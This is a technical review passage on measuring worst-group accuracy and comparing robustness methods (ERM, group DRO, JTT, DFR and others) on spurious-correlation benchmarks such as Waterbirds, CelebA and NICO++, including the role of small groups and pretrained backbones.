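In their experiments on worst-group accuracy, Mussard and colleagues picked $K$ classes and $K$ styles, giving $K^2$ groups. Each class kept all its training images in one style and only 5%, 10% or 20% of them in the others, while the validation and test sets were balanced. As $K$ grew, worst-group accuracy fell to almost zero on some datasets, though overall accuracy remained fairly high. At $K = 12$, no method that trained without group labels clearly beat ERM on any of eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues think that greater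 variety makes models rely less on style. They also note that scores this low make methods hard to tell apart, which may partly explain the result.

They model the accuracies of the $K^2$ groups as independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and give the expected minimum as $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln K^2}$. For 64 groups with 100 images each, the formula gives 81.3%. This is slightly too low because, for normally distributed scores, the formula gives an upper bound on the expected drop below the mean. The group accuracies are also not independent, because every picture appears in all the styles, and one that is hard to recognise lowers several scores at once.

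Small groups also make worst-group accuracy less reliable. The texture dataset has 120 images for each combination of class and style, of which at most 24 go into the validation set. If 64 such groups all had a true accuracy of 60%, each score would have a standard error of 10 points, and the lowest of 64 independent scores would average around 36%. That lowest score would be of little use in an automatic hyperparameter search.

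Mussard and colleagues therefore suggest choosing hyperparameters by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. They tested this on six datasets with group subsampling, using 50 training runs per setting. The table gives the final worst-group test accuracy for $K = 8$, where there are 64 groups.

| Dataset | Chosen by average accuracy | By the worst group | By the three worst groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
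| Aircraft | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial scenes | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Using three groups instead of one raised the final score by 4.0 points on average, with most of the gain on birds and plants. The average gain fell to 1.8 points with 16 groups and 0.2 with four, so there is little reason to use this criterion on Waterbirds or CelebA, which have four groups each. With 64 groups, even average accuracy did better than worst-group accuracy on four of the six datasets. Average accuracy has a poor record on CelebA, but the validation sets here are balanced, so it gives every group equal weight.

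### Groups with a handful of images

NICO++, one of the 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues used, has many groups, some of them very small. It has 60 object classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, giving 360 possible groups. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each group. With 50 images, accuracy can only be a multiple of 2%. Yet two methods had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 ± 0.0 and another had 25.0 ± 0.0, so their worst groups can't have had 50 images. The simplest explanation is that these groups had only three or four test images, of which one was classified correctly.

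Other scores fit this explanation. Three methods score 30.6 ± 2.3, which is what two runs at 33.3% and one at 25.0% would give if 2.3 is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{3}$, although Yang and colleagues call it the standard deviation. The dataset's totals also fit. With 360 full groups, it would have 9,000 validation images and 18,000 test images, but it has 274 and 517 fewer. Eleven empty groups would leave gaps of 275 and 550, so perhaps eleven groups are nearly empty, with about 33 test images between them, an average of three each.

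Yang and colleagues list the smallest training group but not the smallest test group, so this is an inference. If it is right, the NICO++ scores contain almost no information about which method is better. One correct image out of four is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 5% to 70%, and one more correct image would raise the score from 25% to 50%.

### Reporting a range instead of a point

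One remedy is to put the uncertainty into the score itself. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, compute an upper and a lower limit for every group,

$$\hat{a}_g \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}_g(1-\hat{a}_g)}{n_g}},$$

and take the minimum over groups of each. The "optimist's" score is the lowest upper limit, and it presumes that a model is good enough until the data show otherwise. The "pessimist's" score is the lowest lower limit, which requires evidence that the model does well on every group.

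Suppose a classifier gets 9 out of 10 images right in one group and 850 out of 1,000 in another. Its worst-group accuracy is 85%. An optimistic estimate is 86.9%, based on the large group, but a pessimistic one is 74.4%, based on the small group, because ten images are too few to rule out a much lower accuracy.

More test images from a neglected group can lower the optimist's score by revealing a failure, so a developer judged by that score might prefer not to collect them. More images normally raise the pessimist's score, because they narrow the range. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this on tabular datasets commonly used in fairness research, training models on growing shares of the data. Both scores tended to rise, presumably in part because more data also made the models better.

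They reject an earlier criterion that multiplies each group's shortfall in accuracy by the group's share of the population. Blond men are 0.9% of CelebA's test images, so with a tolerance of 1%, that criterion would pass a classifier that misclassified all of them.

The limits fail for very small groups. If a classifier gets three out of three images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a lower limit of 100%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson interval for accuracy instead. It includes every candidate accuracy within a set number of standard errors of the observed accuracy, with the standard error calculated from the candidate instead of the observed value. At the usual 95% level, the lower limit for three out of three is 44%. For 160 out of 180 blond men, the interval runs from 83.5% to 92.7%.

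Intervals for every group also show whether the worst group is clearly worse than the next. With many groups, though, some 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. Allowing for 64 groups widens the interval to about ten percentage points either side for a group of 100 images with 90% accuracy. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian one for small groups, and also identifies the smallest disparity detectable at a given group size.

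### What recall leaves out

Even when measured perfectly, worst-group accuracy does not capture precision, the share of images given a label that belong to that class. All the images in a group have the same class, so accuracy within the group is a form of recall, the share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly.

Two hypothetical CelebA classifiers show how much recall and precision can differ. The first correctly classifies 45% of blond men, 86% of blond women, 96% of non-blond women and 99% of non-blond men. The second correctly classifies 89%, 92%, 91% and 93% of these groups, in the same order.

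| Measure on the CelebA test set | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worst-group accuracy | 45.0% | 89.0% |
| Average accuracy | 95.4% | 91.9% |
| Average of the four group accuracies | 81.5% | 91.3% |
| Precision of "blond" | 82.6% | 63.5% |
| Precision of "blond" among men | 51.8% | 23.3% |

The second classifier finds nearly twice as many blond men, but it also labels 527 non-blond men as blond, compared with 75 for the first. These errors hardly affect worst-group accuracy, because 527 mistakes among 7,535 non-blond men still leave an accuracy of 93% for that group. In a photo search, the second classifier would be better for finding as many blond men as possible but worse for avoiding incorrect results.

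Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained models. On several datasets, the lowest precision of any class fell almost linearly as worst-group accuracy rose. They warn that this matters in medical diagnosis, where a model with high worst-group accuracy may raise many false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common each class is, as Sutariya and Petersen point out. If half the test images showed blond people, the second classifier would have a precision of 91.9% without any change in its behaviour. Some of the trade-off on CelebA is therefore due to the rarity of blond hair in the test set, and precision is a poor way to compare groups that differ in how common the class is.

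### Other measures

Adjusted accuracy is the average of the group accuracies. It rose with worst-group accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and it is much less noisy. For the second classifier above, adjusted accuracy has a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the accuracy on blond men. Averaging also avoids the downward bias that comes from taking the minimum. But it can hide a failure on one group, since three groups at 97% and one at 60% average 87.8%.

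When a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Yang and colleagues report that this error is negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy and describe that as another trade-off. But lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation would mean that calibration and worst-group accuracy improve together.

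Comparing calibration between groups is difficult because the measured calibration error is higher in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated classifier had a confidence close to 90% on every image, and each group were split evenly into ten bins, chance alone would produce an error of about 5.7 points for 180 blond men but 0.9 points for 7,535 non-blond men. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen includes a version of the measure that corrects for this bias.

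AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model separates the classes, whatever threshold is used to divide them. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Because it needs examples of both classes, on CelebA it could be computed for all men or all women but not for blond men alone. In a test on 1,757 chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found that the share of ill patients whom a model correctly did not label healthy differed significantly between racial groups, while AUROC did not. The model seemed to rank patients about equally well in each group, but using the same threshold for every group produced different error rates.

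## Which methods helped in the large comparison studies?

Papers on new methods usually report the improvement over ordinary training (ERM), so the reported gain depends on how well ERM does. On Waterbirds and CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy varies greatly between papers.

| Study | Choice of ERM model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sagawa and colleagues | standard settings, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% |
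| Sagawa and colleagues | best of a wider search | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | best of 50 settings, by worst-group accuracy | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | best of 16 settings, by worst-class accuracy | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Group DRO beat ERM by 27.7 points on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA in the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues, but by only 1.6 and 7.2 points in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. Group DRO scored 4.3 and 2.0 points lower in the Idrissi experiments, so most of the drop in the gap came from a better ERM baseline.

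Idrissi and colleagues trained each network for up to 360 passes through the data on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, then kept the setting and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. With 50 settings, they chose among up to 18,000 candidates for Waterbirds and 3,000 for CelebA. ERM ignores group labels during training, but this procedure uses them to pick a stopping point where the network happens to do well on the minority.

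Averaged over their four datasets, ERM lost 15.6 points when they selected by average accuracy instead, and 9.4 points when they allowed only a weak weight penalty and no early stopping. But a strong penalty alone cannot explain the CelebA result, because the winning ERM setting had a penalty of 0.1, the same strength at which Sagawa and colleagues measured 37.8%. The learning rate and the stopping point probably matter more.

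The number of settings tried seems less important. ERM's five best settings all reached at least 79.4% on Waterbirds and 75.4% on CelebA, and a random 16 of the 50 settings would include at least one of those five 87% of the time. A 16-setting search over the same ranges would therefore usually have found a much better ERM model than Yang and colleagues did, provided the selection rule picked it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from that rule, the ranges searched and the length of training.

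### Seven methods with a large tuning budget

Idrissi and colleagues compared ERM, JTT, group DRO and four kinds of balancing on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The first text dataset, MultiNLI, contains sentence pairs, and negation words are more common in the contradictions. The second, CivilComments, contains online comments that the classifier must label as toxic or not. Its attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim.

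Every method got 50 random hyperparameter settings per dataset, with five runs per setting. JTT has six hyperparameters, group DRO five and the others four, so 50 settings cover JTT's search space less thoroughly. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
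| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues also tested whether the methods within each half of the table differed by more than chance. Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the only such difference was group DRO's better result on MultiNLI. Among the four that don't, it was class subsampling's worse result on CivilComments. By this test, JTT was no better than a well-tuned ERM.

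The paper illustrates the MultiNLI result with a pair of sentences in which the narrator remembers who brought the coffee in one and forgets it in the other. Group DRO correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, relying heavily on the word "remembering", while the two group-balancing methods misclassified it. One hand-picked pair is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the paper's argument that balancing limits what the network can learn from the rest of the data.

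Group subsampling was also the quickest per pass through the data, at 5 minutes compared with 39 for group DRO, but each of its passes covers only the images it keeps. On CelebA, the best subsampled model processed about 45,000 images in total and the best group DRO model about 2.5 million. On Waterbirds, subsampling processed about 39,000 images in 175 passes through its 224 images, while group DRO processed 29,000 in six passes through the full set.

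### Twelve datasets without group labels

Yang and colleagues ran a broader study of 20 methods on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, chose the best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. Their main results are for the case where neither the training nor the validation data have group labels.

Some methods work differently without attribute labels. Group DRO treats each class as a group, so it balances the losses of classes. LISA normally blends pairs of examples selected by class and attribute, but here it has identical scores to Mixup, which blends random pairs. The main table covers 17 methods and omits three designed to find features or predictions that work across attribute values, presumably because they need the attribute labels.

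The table below gives the worst-group accuracy of five of the methods. CRT, like DFR, refits only the final layer. The letters mark the shifts that Yang and colleagues found in each dataset: S for spurious correlation, A for attribute imbalance, C for class imbalance and M for missing attribute values.

| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | JTT | Group DRO on classes | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
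| Waterbirds | S, A, C | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 76.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | S, C | 57.6% | 48.3% | 68.3% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | S, A, C | 50.1% | 57.9% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | A, C | 41.7% | 60.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | A, C | 63.2% | 51.0% | 61.5% | 67.8% | 64.4% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | C | 80.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 80.2% |
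| NICO++ (objects in contexts) | A, C, M | 35.0% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 38.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | S | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | A | 66.4% | 65.1% | 64.1% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | A | 68.6% | 64.9% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | M | 76.8% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| Living17 (animals) | M | 27.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
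| **Average** | | 59.9% | 60.1% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 66.2% |

DFR, CRT and a reweighted version of CRT (65.4%) had the three highest averages. Of the 16 alternatives to ERM, four had lower averages than ERM and three, including JTT, were within 0.2 points of it. On CelebA, JTT did worse than ERM both in this comparison and in the study by Idrissi and colleagues.

DFR's average advantage over ERM comes from four of the twelve datasets. It beat ERM by 10 to 34 points on Waterbirds, CelebA, CXRMultisite and CheXpert, but was 0.6 points worse on average across the other eight. The artificially balanced validation images in Waterbirds probably also raise DFR's score there. Without Waterbirds, CRT averages 65.1% and DFR 64.2%, so CRT has the better claim to first place.

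### Why class balance explains much of the gain

Methods that refit the final layer succeed, so balancing may not help the features at all. Yang and colleagues tested this by training the features and the classifier separately, each with ordinary training, equal draws from every group, or weights inversely proportional to group size. Where attributes were unavailable, they balanced classes instead. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points, averaged over the datasets assigned to each kind of shift.

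| Kind of shift | Balancing the classifier | Balancing the features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Missing attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" concludes that the features learned by ERM are good enough under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but that attribute imbalance requires better features. The evidence for the claim about attribute imbalance is a gain of 1.1 points.

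Class imbalance may account for much of the 8.1-point gain under spurious correlation. Three of the four datasets marked with a spurious correlation (Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite) also have unequal classes. On MetaShift, which does not, CRT gained 1.0 point, DFR lost 0.7 and the best of the 16 alternatives gained 3.0. ERM already scored 82.1% on MetaShift, which left less room for improvement. But across the whole study, CRT beat ERM by an average of 10.0 points on the seven datasets with class imbalance and by only 0.9 on the other five.

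The lack of progress on attribute imbalance also has a simple explanation: existing methods need attribute labels to correct it. MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR have only this shift, and the best alternatives beat ERM there by 0.4 and 0.1 points. Balancing MultiNLI's three classes changes nothing because they are already almost the same size. But when Idrissi and colleagues gave group DRO the real group labels, it beat ERM on MultiNLI by 10.4 points, so existing methods can correct this shift in at least one case.

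### Many attributes and many groups

Group labels stop being enough when there are many attributes. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods with ERM on three datasets:

- **CelebA**, with the usual four groups.
- **Biased MNIST**, a set they built themselves. The classifier has to name a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties, such as the background colour, the texture and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of training images.
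- **GQA-OOD**, a set of questions about photographs, with separate scores for common and rare answers.

On CelebA and Biased MNIST, they report adjusted accuracy, which averages accuracy over the groups and so is higher than worst-group accuracy. On GQA-OOD, they average the scores for common and rare answers. Because of the computation required, they ran each method only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD.

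| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | no | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| LfF | no | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores so that the first feature a network learns does not keep it from learning others. It did best on CelebA, by 0.1 points, and on GQA-OOD, but did not help on Biased MNIST.

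Group reweighting and group DRO helped on CelebA but hurt performance on the other two datasets. For the Biased MNIST scores in the table, the methods received labels for one of the seven properties at a time. They reduced the network's reliance on that property but not on the other six. Labelling all seven did not solve the problem, because seven properties with ten values each form ten million groups, nearly all of which would be empty. Every method that used attribute labels scored below ERM, no matter how many properties had labels.

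On GQA-OOD, group DRO scored 46.9%, slightly better than ERM, when there were only two groups, common and rare answers. It scored 10.8% with 115 groups based on answer type and 19.4% with 133,328 narrower groups.

Shrestha and colleagues also studied the effect of the selection rule. They scored each candidate on the validation set by

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}},$$

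where $p_g$ is a group's share of the data and $\text{Acc}_g$ its accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$, blond men have 0.9% of the weight in CelebA, as they would in average accuracy. With $\alpha = 0$ they have 25%, and with $\alpha = -1$ they have 91%. As $\alpha$ varied, group reweighting and group DRO were among the methods whose accuracy on blond men changed most. Their advantage on CelebA thus depends on a selection rule that gives that group enough weight.

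LfF did poorly on CelebA even after tuning. With its usual hyperparameter, $q = 0.7$, it classified 86% of blond men correctly but did badly on the other groups, and Shrestha and colleagues could not replicate its published result. They got the best average with $q = 0.1$. Yang and colleagues found LfF the weakest of their 17 methods, with an average of 52.9%. But LfF was the best method on Biased MNIST by a wide margin. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, report more generally that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another.

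In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) released SpuCo, a software package with existing methods and two datasets, to make comparisons easier to repeat. According to SpuCo's *Overview*, SpuCoMNIST is a synthetic dataset in which researchers can vary how hard the spurious feature is to learn and how noisy the labels are. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet photographs. In a revised version of the study, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), the team found that all existing methods struggle when there are more groups or classes, and that careful hyperparameter tuning matters most in these harder settings.

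SpuCoAnimals has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs) and eight groups. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) used the SpuCo package to run three standard methods on this dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 80.3% | 8.3% |
| Group DRO | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| Group balancing | 49.9% | 41.1% |

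Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 30 points here, compared with three points or less on CelebA in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Someone choosing between these models would prefer either remedy to ERM only if they cared a great deal about accuracy on the rarest groups.

### Two validation images per minority group

All the studies above had at least a few dozen validation images in the smallest groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. Delzer and Bender studied the effect of having far fewer in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They cut most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images and gave each minority group 1% of both, which is eight training images and two validation images. The test sets were larger. The CelebA one, for example, had 165 blond men.

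They trained a ResNet-18 from random initial weights on each of nine dataset versions, four of them from CelebA and none from Waterbirds. They then applied five remedies to the same trained networks. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate a direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it.

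The fifth remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. For a blond-hair classifier that relies on gender, CFKD could turn a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when the methods that need group labels had correct ones. The two middle columns are for blond hair in CelebA, where one or two groups were rare.

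| Method | Blond hair, two rare groups | Blond hair, one rare group | Average of nine versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 38.2% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 35.8% | 41.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 39.4% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 38.8% | 55.8% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 55.8% | 66.1% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 52.1% | 67.9% | 63.4% |

DFR and group DRO hardly helped on the blond-hair task. Delzer and Bender refitted DFR's final layer on the training images instead of new ones. In most of the datasets, the network already classified nearly all the training images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and refitting changed little. The result is realistic for someone with no images to spare, but it doesn't test DFR as Kirichenko and colleagues designed it.

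CFKD's first place also calls for some caution. Bender helped create the method, and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data with equal groups rather than a human expert. CFKD therefore used information about unbiased data that the other methods lacked. RR-ClArC came close without such a teacher, though its scores sometimes changed by more than ten points when it used automatically inferred group labels.

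A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender selected models for every method except CFKD by the average of the four group accuracies, so a single minority image could move the selection score by 12.5 points. If one model's true accuracy on a minority group were 80% and another's were 40%, the better model would score no higher than the other on two random images 35% of the time. Group DRO did better in some cases with partly wrong group labels than with correct ones, and Delzer and Bender attribute such results to the unreliable selection.

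### Scores in 2026

Papers from 2026 report the following worst-group accuracies on the standard versions of the two benchmarks, except that HSFM used a reduced CelebA training set.

| Method | Use of group labels before final scoring | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Neural classification tree | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SAGE | none | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| HSFM | selection | 93.1% | 89.2% |
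| ProME | fitting and selection | 93.1% | 89.3% |

The newest of these methods, *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), is designed to fill in rare groups with generated images. It sorts each class's training images into clusters of similar pictures and fine-tunes an image generator to imitate each cluster. It then generates as many new images as the training set contains, with more from the small clusters, and trains a network on the old and new images together. Finally, it merges similar clusters, generates a second set with equal numbers of images from each resulting cluster, and refits the network's last layer on that set.

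Most of SAGE's gain comes from refitting the last layer. Adding generated images to the training set raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Refitting an ordinary network's last layer on generated images gave up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result ranged from 84.1% to 88.6% depending on the number of images generated per cluster, which is hard to choose without group labels.

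On CelebA, Luo and colleagues found that refitting on generated images worked much better than refitting on real, group-balanced validation images, which gave only 62.8%. They used a simplified DFR, with a single fit and no $\ell_1$ penalty. When Kirichenko and colleagues dropped either the repeated fits or the penalty, their score of 88.3% fell by only about two or three points. The 62.8% baseline is therefore suspiciously low, and the advantage of generated images may be much smaller than it looks.

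Luo and colleagues also report that SAGE beats all earlier methods that work without group labels, but their comparison leaves out some strong ones. Li and colleagues' method reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, and XRM combined with group DRO reached 89.1% on CelebA.

The highest 2026 scores in the table are only slightly above those of group DRO in 2019, which scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. They are below the 93.8% and 90.2% that Rudner and colleagues reported in 2024. On CelebA, the difference between ProME and the original group DRO corresponds to less than one of the 180 test images of blond men.

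Methods that deal only with the background may have little room left to improve on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds whose backgrounds were unrelated to their class, it reached 91.9% accuracy on its worst group. Methods that start from the biased training set now match or exceed that figure, so many of their remaining errors probably come from difficulty recognising the bird. Training and testing on birds against plain grey gave 95.5%, which suggests that even completely removing the background's influence would add only two or three points with the same kind of network.

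## How much depends on the pretrained model?

Changing the pretrained network can raise worst-group accuracy by far more than two or three points. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) reached 97.2% on the worst Waterbirds group with ordinary training (ERM) and refitting of the last layer, by replacing ResNet-50 with a larger network pretrained on more photographs.

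The backbone is the pretrained network that training on a benchmark starts from. For Waterbirds and CelebA, it is nearly always a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives "following prior work" as its reason for using a pretrained ResNet-50. In 2026, Garg and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* all still used the ImageNet version.

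ImageNet pretraining gives methods a head start on Waterbirds because it trains the backbone to recognise the core feature, the bird, before training on the composite images begins. The usual version, ImageNet-1K, has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which include albatrosses, pelicans and red-breasted mergansers. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a larger version, with about 22,000 classes, includes many of the Waterbirds bird types.

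### Starting from random weights

Izmailov and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining by training one ResNet-50 from random weights and others from several kinds of ImageNet pretraining, then refitting the last layer of each on group-balanced data. The randomly initialised network was not competitive with the pretrained ones on Waterbirds, but trailed them by much less on CelebA. This is probably because CelebA has 162,770 training images and Waterbirds has only 4,795.

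On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a BERT language model reached 73.8% accuracy on the worst group after refitting if it started from pretrained weights, and 45.4% if it started from random ones.

The lack of pretraining may also help to explain the poor results of Delzer and Bender.

### Robust training or a better backbone?

Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining (DFR) to estimate how much usable information about the class a network's features contain. They fitted a new last layer to balanced data and measured how well the network then performed. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 before and after retraining.

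| Training method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group reweighting, early stopping | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

Group DRO's lead of more than 20 points over ERM on Waterbirds disappears after the last layer of each model is refitted. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by as much as two points after this refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO models, except on a satellite image dataset where the refitting data were more recent than the training data. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by finding a good last layer, which DFR can find with less compute.

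The choice of backbone made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, with many architectures and kinds of pretraining. After refitting, worst-group accuracy rose roughly in line with average accuracy. The best model on Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large, beat the refitted ResNet-50 by 6.1 points. ConvNeXt Large is a modern convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. On the satellite images, a smaller ConvNeXt reached 50.6%, compared with 41.6% for ResNet-50 and 42.5% for ResNet-50 with group DRO.

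The evidence that the pretrained model matters is weaker on CelebA. ConvNeXt's 92.2% is 2.8 points above the refitted ResNet-50, and group DRO's best features gained 1.7 points. The test set has 180 images of blond men, so these gains amount to about five and three images, respectively.

A good backbone alone did not give ERM high worst-group accuracy either. Before refitting, the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 51%, from a ResNet-101 whose average accuracy was lower than ConvNeXt's.

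On MultiNLI, a better language model with standard training scored higher than BERT with robust training. DeBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, reached 81.2% with ERM alone and 84.8% after refitting. Group DRO with BERT reached about 78% at best in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues and by Idrissi and colleagues.

### Waterbirds without the Waterbirds training set

Izmailov and colleagues then kept each pretrained backbone unchanged and fitted only a last layer to the balanced validation images. ResNet-50 reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. This is higher than JTT's published 86.7%, but JTT uses group labels only for model selection.

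ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on the larger ImageNet, scored 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Adding a round of ImageNet-1K training before the Waterbirds training appears to have raised the score to 97.2%. If so, the extra training on ordinary photographs added 2.9 points, about ten times the 0.3 points gained from training on the benchmark's own images.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining. CelebA is somewhat better for this purpose because training on it improved every backbone, although one reached 88.3% with only its last layer trained. Training on the dataset matters much more for MultiNLI, where it raised BERT's score from 37.4% to 73.8%.

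### Architecture, pretraining method and pretraining data

Yang and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They also varied the pretraining method. Supervised pretraining uses class labels or hashtags, self-supervised methods such as DINO use images alone, and CLIP matches images with their captions. The pretraining sets included ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K (14 million images) and SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags).

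The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when neither training nor model selection used attribute labels.

| Backbone | Pretraining | ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | supervised, ImageNet-1K | 67.0% | 74.3% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50 | supervised, ImageNet-21K | 74.5% | 75.9% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO, ImageNet-1K | 72.9% | 72.5% | 87.9% |
| ViT-B | supervised, ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 52.6% | 81.2% |
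| ViT-B | supervised, ImageNet-21K | 69.9% | 73.8% | 88.9% |
| ViT-B | supervised, SWAG | 82.7% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet-1K | 63.9% | 64.6% | 90.0% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, 400 million captioned images | 26.5% | 44.4% | 77.4% |

Yang and colleagues found that ResNets tended to do better on Waterbirds and the CheXpert X-rays, and vision transformers on NICO++. Large-scale pretraining is a more likely cause of high Waterbirds scores than the transformer architecture. An earlier study had credited vision transformers with greater robustness after one reached 89.3% on Waterbirds, but Izmailov and colleagues got 88.9% from ConvNeXt, which is not a transformer.

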